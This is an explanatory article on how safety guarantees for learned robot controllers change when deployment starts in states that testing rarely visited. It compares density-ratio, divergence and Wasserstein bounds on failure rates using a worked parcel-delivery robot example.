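# Safety guarantees when deployment starts in states the training data rarely visited

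## What a safety guarantee assumes about where a system starts

A safety guarantee for a learned system is a bound on how often the system will fail, or a proof that it will not fail under stated conditions. Engineers use these guarantees to decide whether a robot or vehicle controller may leave the test site. Each guarantee assumes something about the situations in which the system starts. If those situations become more or less common after deployment, the stated failure rate can be wrong even if the tests were done correctly and the system hasn't changed.

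Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act over a sequence of steps. For a robot that delivers parcels along pavements, the state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed, the kerb and the pedestrian ahead. An action is a motor command. The policy is the rule, usually learned, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, here a delivered parcel or a failure such as a collision. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of statistical guarantees, lists the distribution of starting states as part of what defines a reinforcement learning problem. The training start distribution is how often each starting state occurred in the episodes used to train or test the policy,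 and the deployment start distribution is how often each occurs once the robot is in use.

The start enters the mathematics of an episode only once. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the probability of a whole episode τ as the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of every later transition T under the policy π:

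P(τ) = P(s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, π(s₀)) × T(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) × …

The starting state affects the rest of the run. A robot that begins beside a kerb, for example, spends its next few seconds beside a kerb. The state-visitation distribution captures this effect by measuring how often a policy passes through each state, averaged over the steps of its episodes. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (Xiao, 2022) uses a version that counts early steps more heavily than late ones. When the starting state varies, this distribution is the average of the distributions from each single start, weighted by the start probabilities, so changing those probabilities changes where the same policy spends its time.

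### What an average of 0.1% can hide

Suppose the manufacturer tested the delivery robot in 10,000 episodes. In 9,900 of them it started from an ordinary spot on open pavement, and it failed 5 times. The other 100 had rare starts, either beside a kerb or after a manual recovery, when a person has freed a stuck robot and set it down again. The robot also failed 5 times in these. The data sheet lists the overall failure rate of 0.1%, but the rate is about 0.05% for ordinary starts and 5% for rare ones. In deployment 20% of starts are rare, which would raise the overall rate to about 1%, ten times the advertised figure, even though the policy and the pavements haven't changed.

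*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) describes the same pattern in hospital software. Poor results in a small subset of patients barely change the aggregate accuracy, because larger subsets dominate it. Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

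This also happens with robots. *Mulligan* (2026), a project on collecting robot training data, tested one policy 50 times from each of 80 fixed starting states and reports success in 86% of runs overall. Most starts succeeded at or near 100% of the time, but a few positions and angles failed most of the time. The training data covered the range of starts evenly, so thin data cannot explain those failures, and some starts are just harder. The delivery robot's 5% could likewise come from too little practice beside kerbs or from kerbs being difficult, and an assessor cannot tell which from the test record alone.

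An average failure rate limits how many starts can have a much higher one. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows this for prediction methods that output a set of possible answers, and the argument carries over to failure rates because it needs only Markov's inequality. If the average failure probability is α, at most a fraction δ of starts can have a failure probability of α/δ or more. With α = 0.1%, at most 1% of starts can fail a tenth of the time or more, and at most 0.1% can fail every time. The robot's rare group, 1% of starts failing 5% of the time, is well within that limit.

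### An average, a bound for each start, a certified set

An average failure rate is the most common kind of guarantee because it needs no access to the policy's internals. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) certify policies that a vendor delivers as a sealed program. They count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. They then use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the number of failures into an upper limit on the true failure probability at a chosen confidence level. The method requires independent episodes that all follow one distribution, so they draw a fresh starting state for each episode from an initial-state distribution. The certificate therefore applies to that particular distribution of starting states. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) is unusually explicit about this dependence,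 naming the distribution of starting states and calling its statistical bounds a "distribution-dependent assessment" of a fixed policy.

A certified average failure rate sets only a weak limit, from Markov's inequality, on how often the robot fails from a starting state that was rare in testing. It sets no limit for a state that was absent from testing, so the robot could fail from there every time and the certified average would still be true.

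Some guarantees give each starting state its own bound. One way to get such a bound is with a barrier function B, which assigns every state a score. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out three conditions: the score is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it does not rise as the system runs. If these hold, the chance of staying safe from a start x₀ is at least 1 − B(x₀). For example, a score of 0.02 beside the kerb means at least a 98% chance of a safe run, even if starts there were rarely tested. The same bounds can also apply to a group of starts, as in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), where they hold for every start within a stated distance of the goal.

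Such a bound is hard to obtain. As Colombo notes, Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman showed in 2012 that finite data cannot yield a guarantee for each input without assumptions about the distribution behind them. A guarantee for each input therefore needs something more, such as a trusted model of how the robot moves. A barrier function learned from data has the same problem, and Cao and colleagues warn that its conditions may fail elsewhere even when they appear to hold on the training data. So when the robot starts in a state absent from training, a barrier function gives a bound only if it has been proved, not just fitted to data. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) lists a separate guarantee for each group of inputs among the workable relaxations. For the robot, that would mean one failure rate for ordinary starts and another for rare ones.

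A certified start set is a set of states from which a proof or a statistical certificate establishes that the policy stays safe. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use a proof in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. They begin with the entire set of permitted starts and compute, step by step, which states the system could reach under the controller, always rounding outward so that no possible path is left out. If the reachable states include no unsafe state within H steps, the controller is certified safe to horizon H. If at some step the next set of reachable states also fits inside the current one, the certificate has no time limit.

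The guarantee covers every start inside the safe set equally, whether it is common or occurs once in a million runs, and whether or not it appeared in training. It does not cover starts outside the set, though these are not necessarily dangerous. Kresse and colleagues stress that a controller without a certificate may still be safe. Safety filters, which override a policy's action when it would lead out of the safe set, have the same limit. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states that the filtered system must start inside the set, so the proof does not apply if an operator places the robot outside it. If the certificate is statistical, however, the assessor still has to ask which starts produced the data.

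### Four changes that people confuse

Engineers tend to use "distribution shift" for any difference between training and deployment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five parts, each with its own mechanism: the initial state, the observation o of that state, the action a that the running policy produces, the next state s′, and the reward r.

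p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

By their definition, a shift requires a change in at least one of the five mechanisms. Changes in two of these matter less here, the reward and the way the hardware executes the policy. The second changes, for instance, when engineers round the policy's numbers to fit a cheaper chip.

A change in the starts means a change in p(s₀), the distribution of states at reset. The robot's move from 1% to 20% rare starts changes only this distribution. It is also an example of covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct response to each input stays the same. A start includes the whole scene, not only the robot's position, so Wibowo and colleagues count the weather and road layout in a driving simulator as part of the start when the simulator fixes them at reset.

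When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. For example, worn tyres lengthen the robot's stopping distance. A change in observation alters the sensor reading for the same state, as when someone knocks the camera out of alignment.

In the remaining case, a new policy leads the system into new states. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the robot and it learns a shortcut along the kerb. It now meets kerbs constantly, although every episode still begins on open pavement. Wibowo and colleagues do not count this as a shift in the starting states, or as a shift at all, because only the learned policy changed. They treat the gap between a fixed dataset and the states a learned policy visits the same way. That gap is the central concern of offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no further interaction.

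Where these lines fall depends on two decisions by the assessor. The first is where an episode begins. If the robot drives itself to the kerb halfway through a delivery, the kerb is a visited state, but it becomes a start state if a person then frees the robot and restarts the policy there. The distinction can matter a good deal. In *RoboRecover* (2026), six policies each succeeded at least 85.17% of the time from predefined starts, but the highest success rate from mid-task points was 64.40%. The second decision is what the state includes. Heavy parcels create new start states if the state includes the parcel's weight; otherwise, they look like a change in dynamics.

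Which guarantees still hold depends on what has changed. If only the starting states change, a guarantee about the average becomes unreliable, but a valid bound for each start still holds, as does a certified set for starts inside it. *CLEAR* (2025) similarly notes that prediction intervals that hold for each input stay valid when input frequencies change, as long as the response to each input is stable. A change in dynamics or observation can break all three kinds of guarantee, because each describes the old loop of sensing, acting and moving. A new policy also changes that loop, so it needs a new guarantee.

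Changes in the starting state and the sensor can also mask each other. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. The camera shows "left" in 70% of starts both times, so a comparison of first images would find no difference. The changes might be detectable from the mirrored motion, but only once the agent moves.

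### The density ratio and the support gap

The density ratio measures a change in the starts. It is a state's probability in deployment divided by its probability in training. For the robot's rare starts it is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20, and for ordinary starts it is 0.80 / 0.99, about 0.81. Each rare test episode must therefore be given 20 times its original weight.

Xiao measures the mismatch between two distributions by the largest ratio over all states, which is 20 here. Under-representing awkward starts in testing raises this measure much more than over-representing them does. Had the manufacturer tested with 20% rare starts and deployed with 1%, the largest ratio would be 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.24. Visitation in Xiao's sense is a weighted average over starts, so no state later on the route can become more than 20 times as frequent as it was in testing, provided the policy, the dynamics and the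 mix within each group stay the same.

A support gap exists where states that occur in deployment have zero probability in training, which makes the density ratio infinite. If the robot moves to a district with tram tracks and none of its test episodes could begin on one, there are no old results to scale up. Grouping starts together can hide such a gap. If all 100 rare test starts took place on dry days, for example, the ratio of 20 is also applied to wet kerbs, which nobody tested. Conversely, a start missing from 10,000 episodes does not prove a support gap, since it may have been possible but very unlikely.

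### The order of work

An assessor does best to start with the steps that take the least effort, which need documents and logs, and leave those that need robot time for later. Steier gives compatible advice for learned policies in general, which is to verify a guarantee's assumptions before relying on it, estimate coverage before committing, and hold off deployment while coverage is poor.

1. Write down the guarantee and its start distribution. Record the kind of guarantee, the version of the policy and what counts as an episode. For the robot this reads "average failure rate, 0.1%, 99 ordinary starts to 1 rare".
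2. Bound the loss, meaning the worst failure rate that the new mix of starts could produce.
3. Check coverage. Find out whether the data contain the deployment starts and the states they lead to, and look for support gaps.
4. Test for a mismatch between the starts in the test record and those in the deployment logs.
5. Re-estimate the failure rate by giving old episodes the weights of the new mix. This works only where the density ratio is finite.
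6. Run the system from rare starts and count failures. Five failures in 100 episodes is a thin basis for a figure that will dominate the total.
7. Restrict or retrain. Either the robot hands unfamiliar starts to a person, or the manufacturer trains it on them and begins again at step 1 with a new policy.

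## Converting a measured failure rate into a bound for new starts

Suppose that only the starts change, and that the policy and the dynamics stay as they were in testing. An episode that begins in state s₀ then has a fixed probability of failure, f(s₀). To compute it, list every failing episode that begins there, multiply the transition probabilities along each one, and add up the products:

f(s₀) = sum over failing episodes of T(s₁ | s₀, π(s₀)) × T(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) × …

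The start distribution does not appear in this formula. It matters only when one averages f over the starts. Write Q(s) for the probability of a start in training and P(s) for its probability in deployment. Then:

old failure rate p = sum over s of Q(s) × f(s)

new failure rate p′ = sum over s of P(s) × f(s)

Changing how often each start occurs therefore changes only the weights used to average the failure probability over starts. For the delivery robot, changing the weights from 99% and 1% to 80% and 20% raises the overall failure rate from 0.1% to 1.04%.

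Anyone who knows f for every kind of start can compute this sum and needs no bound. But a data sheet often gives only p, and the assessor then has to bound p′ using p and some measure of how far P differs from Q. f must also be the same in testing and deployment. It isn't if the policy keeps learning after release, or if something outside the recorded state affects the run, such as older batteries in the deployed fleet.

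### Four bounds

The simplest bound uses the density ratio P(s)/Q(s). If the ratio never exceeds C, then P(s) ≤ C × Q(s) for every start. Multiplying both sides by f(s) and adding over all starts gives

p′ ≤ C × p.

The robot's largest ratio is 20, so its new failure rate is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

Total variation distance leads to a bound that adds instead of multiplying. The change in the failure rate, p′ − p, is the sum of (P(s) − Q(s)) × f(s). Only starts that became more common can push this sum up, and f is never more than 1, so the sum is at most the total probability that those starts gained. That total is the total variation distance, TV:

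p′ ≤ p + TV.

The robot's rare starts rose from 1% to 20% of all starts, so the distance is 0.19 and the bound is 0.1% + 19% = 19.1%. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) gives the general form, which multiplies the distance by the range of the quantity being averaged. This tightens the bound when a proof already limits f. If a barrier function showed that the robot fails at most 10% of the time from any start, the range would be 0.1, and the bound would drop to 0.1% + 0.1 × 19% = 2%.

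The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average over training starts of the squared gap between the density ratio and 1. To use it, write the change in the failure rate as

p′ − p = sum over s of Q(s) × (P(s)/Q(s) − 1) × (f(s) − p).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares. The first root-mean-square here is √χ², and the second is the standard deviation of f across training starts. Since f lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most p(1 − p), which gives

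p′ ≤ p + √(χ² × p(1 − p)).

For the robot, χ² = 0.19²/0.99 + 0.19²/0.01 = 3.65, and the bound is 6.1%. Using the true variance of f instead of p(1 − p) would make the bound exactly 1.04%, because Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when there are only two groups of starts. But an assessor who knows that variance already knows the failure rate of each group.

The last of the four uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over deployment starts of the logarithm of the density ratio. For the robot it is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.99) + 0.20 × ln(20) = 0.43 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The bound rests on the data-processing inequality: no processing of a sample can make it easier to tell which of two distributions the sample came from. Whether an episode failed is a processed version of its start, with some luck added. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's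 inequality for random variables*, make this exact for any function with values between 0 and 1. Their proof attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to each sample, which for the robot amounts to declaring a failure whenever the number is at most f(s). The result is

kl(p′, p) ≤ KL(P, Q), where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The largest p′ that satisfies this is 11.3%, which takes a few lines of code to find. Gerchinovitz and colleagues' weaker version, p′ ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p), can be worked out by hand and gives 16.2%.

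| Measure of the change in starts | Bound on the new failure rate p′ | Robot's measure | Robot's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, C | C × p | 20 | 2.0% |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ² | p + √(χ² × p(1 − p)) | 3.65 | 6.1% |
| KL divergence | largest p′ with kl(p′, p) ≤ KL | 0.43 nats | 11.3% |
| Total variation distance, TV | p + TV | 0.19 | 19.1% |

The KL bound is easy to misuse in two ways. One is to convert the divergence into a total variation distance first, with Pinsker's inequality. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) states the inequality for divergences in bits, where total variation is at most √(KL × ln 2 / 2). In nats, the limit is √(KL/2). This gives a distance of 0.46 and a bound of 46.4%, four times the bound from using the divergence directly. The other mistake is to swap the distributions. KL(Q, P) is only 0.18 nats, and putting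 it into the formula would give 5.8%, but no proof supports that figure as a bound.

### Why the four figures differ

All four bounds are correct, so an assessor may use the smallest. They differ because each measure reduces the change in starting states to a single number, and each bound must hold for the worst change that would give that number.

Suppose the robot always fails from one set of starts, which makes up exactly 0.1% of training starts, and never fails from any other. A total variation distance of 0.19 would allow that set to become 191 times as common in deployment. A KL divergence of 0.43 nats would allow 113 times, and a chi-squared divergence of 3.65 would allow 61 times. The set can't actually become more than 20 times as common, because no start does, but only the largest density ratio gives that limit.

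The 2% is also the exact worst case if the assessor knows the two mixes of starts and the overall test failure rate of 0.1%. If all ten test failures came from the 100 rare starts, those starts would fail 10% of the time. They make up 20% of the new starts, so the new failure rate would be 2%. Suwandi proves that, in general, the largest ratio is the smallest multiplier that works for every non-negative loss, because all the loss could fall where the ratio is largest.

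The other bounds also tighten less than the density-ratio bound when the policy improves. Suppose the manufacturer cuts the measured failure rate tenfold, to 0.01%, and the starts change as before. The density-ratio bound also falls tenfold, to 0.2%, but the chi-squared bound falls only to 1.9%, the KL bound to 7.6% and the total variation bound to 19.0%. For a very reliable system, the total variation bound almost equals the total variation distance.

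Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, found the weakness of the chi-squared bound in the related problem of bounding how much a rare event's probability changes when a model's parameters change slightly. The usual Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the relative change grows like 1/√p as the event's probability p falls, although one would expect the true sensitivity to stay moderate. They call the bound "rather useless" for rare events. For the robot, the corresponding factor, √((1 − p)/p), is about 32 at a failure rate of 0.1% and would be 3 at 10%.

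The density-ratio and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds are two members of one family. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, studied predictors that move to a new distribution of inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1, they show that

p′ ≤ (d_α × p)^((α − 1)/α), for any order α above 1.

Here d_α is a kind of average of the density ratio that gives more weight to large ratios as α rises. At order 2 it is the plain average of the ratio over deployment starts, which is 4.65 for the robot. The bound is then 6.8%, slightly above the chi-squared figure because this version does not subtract the mean. At order 10 the bound is 2.5%. As α grows without limit, d_α approaches the largest ratio and the bound approaches 2%. Mansour and colleagues also show that this family of bounds is almost tight. They construct a new distribution by making all the inputs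 on which the predictor errs more common by the same factor, as in the set of always-failing starts above.

### What an assessor has to know

The density-ratio bound is the tightest for the robot, but it requires the most knowledge, because the limit C has to hold for every start, however unusual. Suppose 0.1% of deployment starts are on steel ramps, which the test procedure chose with probability one in a million, and the other rare starts make up 19.9%. The largest ratio rises to 1,000 and the bound to 100%. The other three bounds barely change, because each averages over starts and ramps are a tiny share of them. Chi-squared now gives 6.9%, KL 11.4% and total variation still 19.1%.

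A simple repair is to set aside the starts with extreme ratios. Choose a cutoff c. Starts with a ratio of at most c contribute no more than c × p to the new failure rate, and the rest contribute no more than their own probability in deployment, even if the robot fails every time:

p′ ≤ c × p + (probability in deployment of a start with ratio above c).

With a cutoff of 20, the ramps add 0.1 percentage points and the bound is 2.1%. Suwandi uses the same idea for an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. The error in the agent's expected return is at most the probability of reaching a poorly covered branch, plus a term that grows with the square root of the cutoff. Suwandi proves that both terms are necessary. The bound can be useful even when the largest ratio is infinite.

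A tester can also keep the ratio small when designing the tests. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) certify that an AI system is unlikely to fail in a way that testing has not yet revealed. Their certificate applies to a different mix of tasks only if the tester knows the ratio between the two mixes and the ratio has an upper limit B. The tester can guarantee this limit by drawing a share 1/B of the test tasks from the deployment mix. For example, if a quarter of the robot's test starts had come from the deployment mix, 5.75% of all test starts would have been rare. The largest ratio would then have been about 3.5 and the measured failure rate about 0.34%, giving a bound of 1.2%, close to the true rate of 1.04%.

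Sorting starts into groups can hide a support gap, as with the untested wet kerbs. It can also make the divergence between two distributions look too small, because by the data-processing inequality, grouping can never increase the divergence.

If half of the rare deployment starts were wet, the chi-squared divergence, the KL divergence and the largest ratio would all be infinite. Total variation would not change, because dry rare starts would gain 9 percentage points and wet ones 10, for the same total of 19. Total variation stays at 0.19 as long as no ordinary start became more common and no rare start became less common.

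### When the rare starts were never tested

Now suppose the manufacturer tested only the 9,900 ordinary starts. With 5 failures, the measured rate is about 0.05%, lower than before. But 20% of deployment starts fall in a support gap, so the largest density ratio is infinite. The chi-squared and KL divergences are also infinite, since Gerchinovitz and colleagues define them that way whenever deployment includes something with zero probability in training. The bounds based on these three quantities then allow any failure rate up to 100%.

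Of the four bounds, only the total variation bound still works. The total variation distance is 0.20, so the new failure rate is at most 20.05%. The repaired density-ratio bound, which counts every untested start as a failure, gives 20.04%.

These figures look as crude as the earlier 19.1%, but here the data support nothing better. The deployment failure rate would be 20.04% if the robot failed every time beside a kerb and 0.04% if it never failed there, and the 9,900 ordinary episodes fit both possibilities equally well. The 100 rare test starts, 1% of the test effort, lower the worst case from 20% to 2%.

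### A shift in the starts does not compound

If the policy and dynamics are fixed, a mismatch in the starts doesn't grow as an episode goes on, even though an unusual start may lead to unusual states later.

Write P_t(s) and Q_t(s) for the probabilities of being in state s after t steps, in deployment and in training. Let K(s′ | s) be the chance that the system moves from s to s′ in one step under the policy. The same K applies in both cases:

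P_{t+1}(s′) = sum over s of P_t(s) × K(s′ | s)

Q_{t+1}(s′) = sum over s of Q_t(s) × K(s′ | s)

If the density ratio is at most C at one step, it is at most C at every later step. When P_t(s) ≤ C × Q_t(s) for every s, multiplying both sides by K(s′ | s) and summing over s gives P_{t+1}(s′) ≤ C × Q_{t+1}(s′), and the same argument applies to each step after that.

For total variation, subtract the two equations and take absolute values:

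sum over s′ of |P_{t+1}(s′) − Q_{t+1}(s′)| ≤ sum over s′ and s of |P_t(s) − Q_t(s)| × K(s′ | s) = sum over s of |P_t(s) − Q_t(s)|

The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The equality holds because the chances of moving from s to all possible next states add up to 1. Total variation is half of each side, so it cannot rise from one step to the next. It may well fall, because a few minutes after leaving the kerb, the robot is driving along open pavement like any other. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* contains the matching result for KL divergence, which cannot increase when both processes follow the same transition law.

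Dividing an episode's probability in deployment by its probability in training cancels all the transition probabilities and leaves P(s₀)/Q(s₀). Each of the four measures is therefore the same for complete episodes as for starts, and the bounds apply whether a collision happens in the first second or the tenth minute.

The total variation bound is looser for a quantity that adds up during an episode. If the guarantee concerns the number of near misses over H steps, with at most one per step, the total can range from 0 to H, and the bound becomes the old average plus H × TV. The factor of H comes from the total's wider range, since the mismatch is unchanged.

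Changes in the policy or the dynamics do compound. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, a method for adapting a safe policy to a new task, give a bound that shows the contrast:

p′ ≤ p × α₀ × α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T

The factor α₀, which appears once, is the largest density ratio of the starts. Each later factor limits how many times more likely the new policy and dynamics make any combination of action and next state at that step. If only the starts change, all the later factors are 1 and the formula reduces to the density-ratio bound. If the starts stay the same but a retrained policy makes some actions up to 1% more likely at each step, the multiplier over 200 steps is 1.01²⁰⁰, about 7.3. At 5% it is about 17,000, and the bound is useless. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very conservative for long episodes.

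Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, show the same thing for changed dynamics, using total variation instead of ratios. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, a change of ε in the dynamics can shift the state-visitation distribution by up to 99ε in total variation, while a change of ε in the start distribution can shift it by at most ε. Errors that a policy makes by straying from its training data are a separate problem, because they come from its choices rather than from where its episodes begin.

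### Starts that are new but close to old ones

None of the four bounds depends on how similar two starts are. Suppose the robot was tested from painted marks on the pavement, and in deployment people set it down 2 cm away from them. If none of the new positions coincides with a mark, the largest density ratio is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, even though the robot will probably behave almost as it did in testing.

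The Wasserstein distance, W₁, takes similarity into account. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, here at most 2 cm. To use it, the assessor also needs a smoothness constant L: moving the start by a distance d changes the chance of failure by at most L × d. Pair each deployment start with a training start in the way that keeps the average distance smallest. Within each pair the chances of failure differ by at most L times the distance, so on average

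p′ ≤ p + L × W₁.

If the robot's chance of failure changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per centimetre, the new failure rate is at most 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3%.

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a version for whole episodes. They ask how much an agent's expected value, meaning the reward it can still expect to collect, differs between training and deployment when one adds the difference over all H steps. The part due to a change in the starts is at most

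L_s × H × W₁(deployment starts, training starts),

where L_s limits how fast the value changes from one state to a nearby one. A second term covers changed dynamics and is zero when they stay the same. The factor H comes from adding up the steps. A bound on the chance of failure in one episode doesn't need it, as long as L describes how smoothly that chance varies with the start.

Unlike the four earlier bounds, Qian and colleagues' theorem assumes that when the dynamics are unchanged, the Wasserstein distance between the two state distributions does not grow from one step to the next. Total variation provably cannot grow in this case, but the Wasserstein distance can, because the dynamics can drive nearby states apart. Two robots that start 2 cm apart at the edge of a kerb may be half a metre apart a second later, one on the pavement and the other in the road. The bound L × W₁ avoids this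 assumption by treating the whole episode as part of f, but L is then large if the dynamics separate nearby states in this way.

Smoothness is hardest to establish where safety matters most. Near a drop, moving the start by 2 cm can raise the failure rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. L, the limit on how fast the failure rate can change with distance, must then be about 50 percentage points per centimetre. Because the same L applies to the whole space, the bound is useless even far from the drop.

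A steep but continuous rise in failure probability also loosens the Wasserstein bound. Suppose the robot's ordinary and rare starts are 3 m apart. Moving 19% of the probability from ordinary to rare starts then gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.57 m. If the chance of failure rose evenly from 0.05% to 5% over the 3 m, the bound would be 1.04%, which equals the true rate. If it rose only in the last 10 cm before the kerb, the bound would be 28%, looser than the total variation bound.

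An assessor who knows where the failure probability changes abruptly can count every pair of starts on opposite sides of such a change as a possible failure, and use the smoothness constant for the other pairs. If 1% of the 2 cm displacements carry the robot over the edge of a kerb, the bound becomes 0.1% + 0.2% + 1% = 1.3%. The assessor also has to choose how to measure distance between states. The choice is natural for positions but much less so for a start after a manual recovery, when the robot may be in a familiar place with a wheel out of line.

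The experiments by Qian and colleagues do not test the part of their bound that concerns starts, because they varied the dynamics and not the starts. They trained agents in two small simulated worlds, Taxi and Cliff Walking, while the environment replaced up to 70% of the agents' actions with random ones, and then evaluated the agents without the interference. The gap between training and deployment widened as the interference increased, which supports the prediction about changed dynamics.

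### Allowing for a limited number of tests

So far p has been the measured rate, 10 failures in 10,000 episodes. If the true rate under the training starts is higher, a bound based on the measured rate will be too low. Replacing p with its upper confidence limit addresses this. For a policy that failed in k of N independent episodes, Cloete and colleagues compute this limit the same way as the Clopper–Pearson method. It is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have only a small probability β. For 10 failures in 10,000 episodes and β = 5%, the limit is 0.17%.

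All four bounds rise with p at failure rates this low, so the limit can simply take its place. If the assessor knows the change in the starts exactly, the results hold with the same 95% confidence:

| Bound | With the measured rate, 0.10% | With the 95% upper limit, 0.17% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| KL divergence | 11.3% | 12.6% |
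| Total variation distance | 19.1% | 19.2% |

Uncertainty in p affects the density-ratio bound most, because the bound multiplies that uncertainty by 20 along with p itself. Even with no failures in 10,000 episodes, the upper limit on p is 0.03%, which makes the bound 0.6%.

The ratio of 20 may also be uncertain. If the manufacturer fixed the share of rare test starts at 1%, that share is exact. If the starts arose by chance, 100 rare ones in 10,000 are consistent with a true share of about 0.8% to 1.2%, which gives a ratio between 16 and 25. A ratio of 25 raises the bound from 3.4% to 4.2%, with somewhat less than 95% confidence because two limits now have to hold at once. The deployment share of 20% is a forecast, and more testing before release will not make it more certain. If 30% of deployment starts are rare, the ratio is 30 and the bound is 5.1%.

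## What learning theory says about errors in rarely visited states

The bounds so far take the policy as given and assume the worst about where it fails, for instance that all ten of the robot's test failures came from rare starts. Learning theory starts from the training examples and gives conditions under which a model trained on few examples of kerbs can still be accurate near one. A model that makes one prediction at a time is simpler to analyse than a policy, because a policy acts many times in a row and one mistake can take it to states its training data never covered.

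### Covariate shift and the right model

Under the covariate shift assumption, the frequency of each input x changes, but the chance of each response y given x stays the same. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) studied how this shift affects a fitted model and proposed weighting each training example by its density ratio.

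Suppose the delivery robot has a component that predicts its stopping distance, which averages 20 cm from ordinary starts and 40 cm from rare starts beside a kerb. Engineers fit the component by least squares to 9,900 ordinary starts and 100 rare ones. If the model predicts the same distance for every start, the best fit is the average, 20.2 cm, which is almost 20 cm too short for the rare starts. A million more starts in the same proportions wouldn't help. Shimodaira's weights raise the prediction to 24 cm, the best single number for deployment, but it is still 16 cm too short for the rare starts.

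A model with one number for each kind of start can represent the truth, so it is correctly specified, and the shift then does much less harm. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. At any given input, the true parameters have an average log-likelihood at least as high as any others, because the gap is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. The true parameters are therefore the best choice under every mix of inputs. Tian also shows that in linear regression, the extra squared error in deployment still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

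The shift affects the constant in front of 1/n. If individual stopping distances vary with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the estimate for ordinary starts has a standard error of 0.05 cm and the estimate for rare starts 0.5 cm. The mean squared error of the estimates is 0.005 cm² under the training mix and 0.052 cm² under the deployment mix, which is about ten times larger but still harmless.

Correct specification doesn't replace data, however. With no rare starts in training, the model's second number could be anything.

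### A bound for models that may be wrong

Engineers seldom know whether a model is correctly specified. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that doesn't require it. It applies to a learner that picks a yes-or-no rule from a fixed class of rules:

error in deployment ≤ error in training + D + λ

The error in training is the chosen rule's error rate over the whole training distribution, which may be higher than its error rate on the examples used to fit it.

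D measures only the part of the shift that changes how often rules in the class disagree with each other. Each pair of rules may disagree more or less often in deployment than in training, and D is the largest such difference in frequency over all pairs. It never exceeds the total variation distance, and for a simple class it can be much smaller.

λ is the best joint error. For each rule in the class, add its error in training to its error in deployment. λ is the smallest such sum.

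The proof compares the learned rule with the joint rule, the one that achieves λ. In deployment, the learned rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most D more often in deployment than in training, and in training they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The learned rule's deployment error is therefore at most its training error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the joint rule's errors in training and deployment.

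Without λ, the bound can be too low. Suppose a component decides whether the robot can safely turn on the spot. Turning is safe from every ordinary start and unsafe beside a kerb. All training starts were ordinary, but 20% of deployment starts are beside a kerb. The class contains only two rules, "always safe" and "always unsafe". They disagree on every input in both training and deployment, so D is zero. "Always safe" makes no errors in training, so without λ the bound on its deployment error would be zero, but the rule is wrong in 20% of deployment starts. The best joint error, λ, is 0% + 20%, and including it raises the bound to exactly 20%.

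The correct answer for each start stayed the same in this example, so covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee a small λ. The same failure can occur in a large neural network that receives no signal distinguishing a kerb from open pavement. If the recorded input omits the kerb altogether, the covariate shift assumption also fails, because the same recorded input has a different correct answer more often in deployment than in training.

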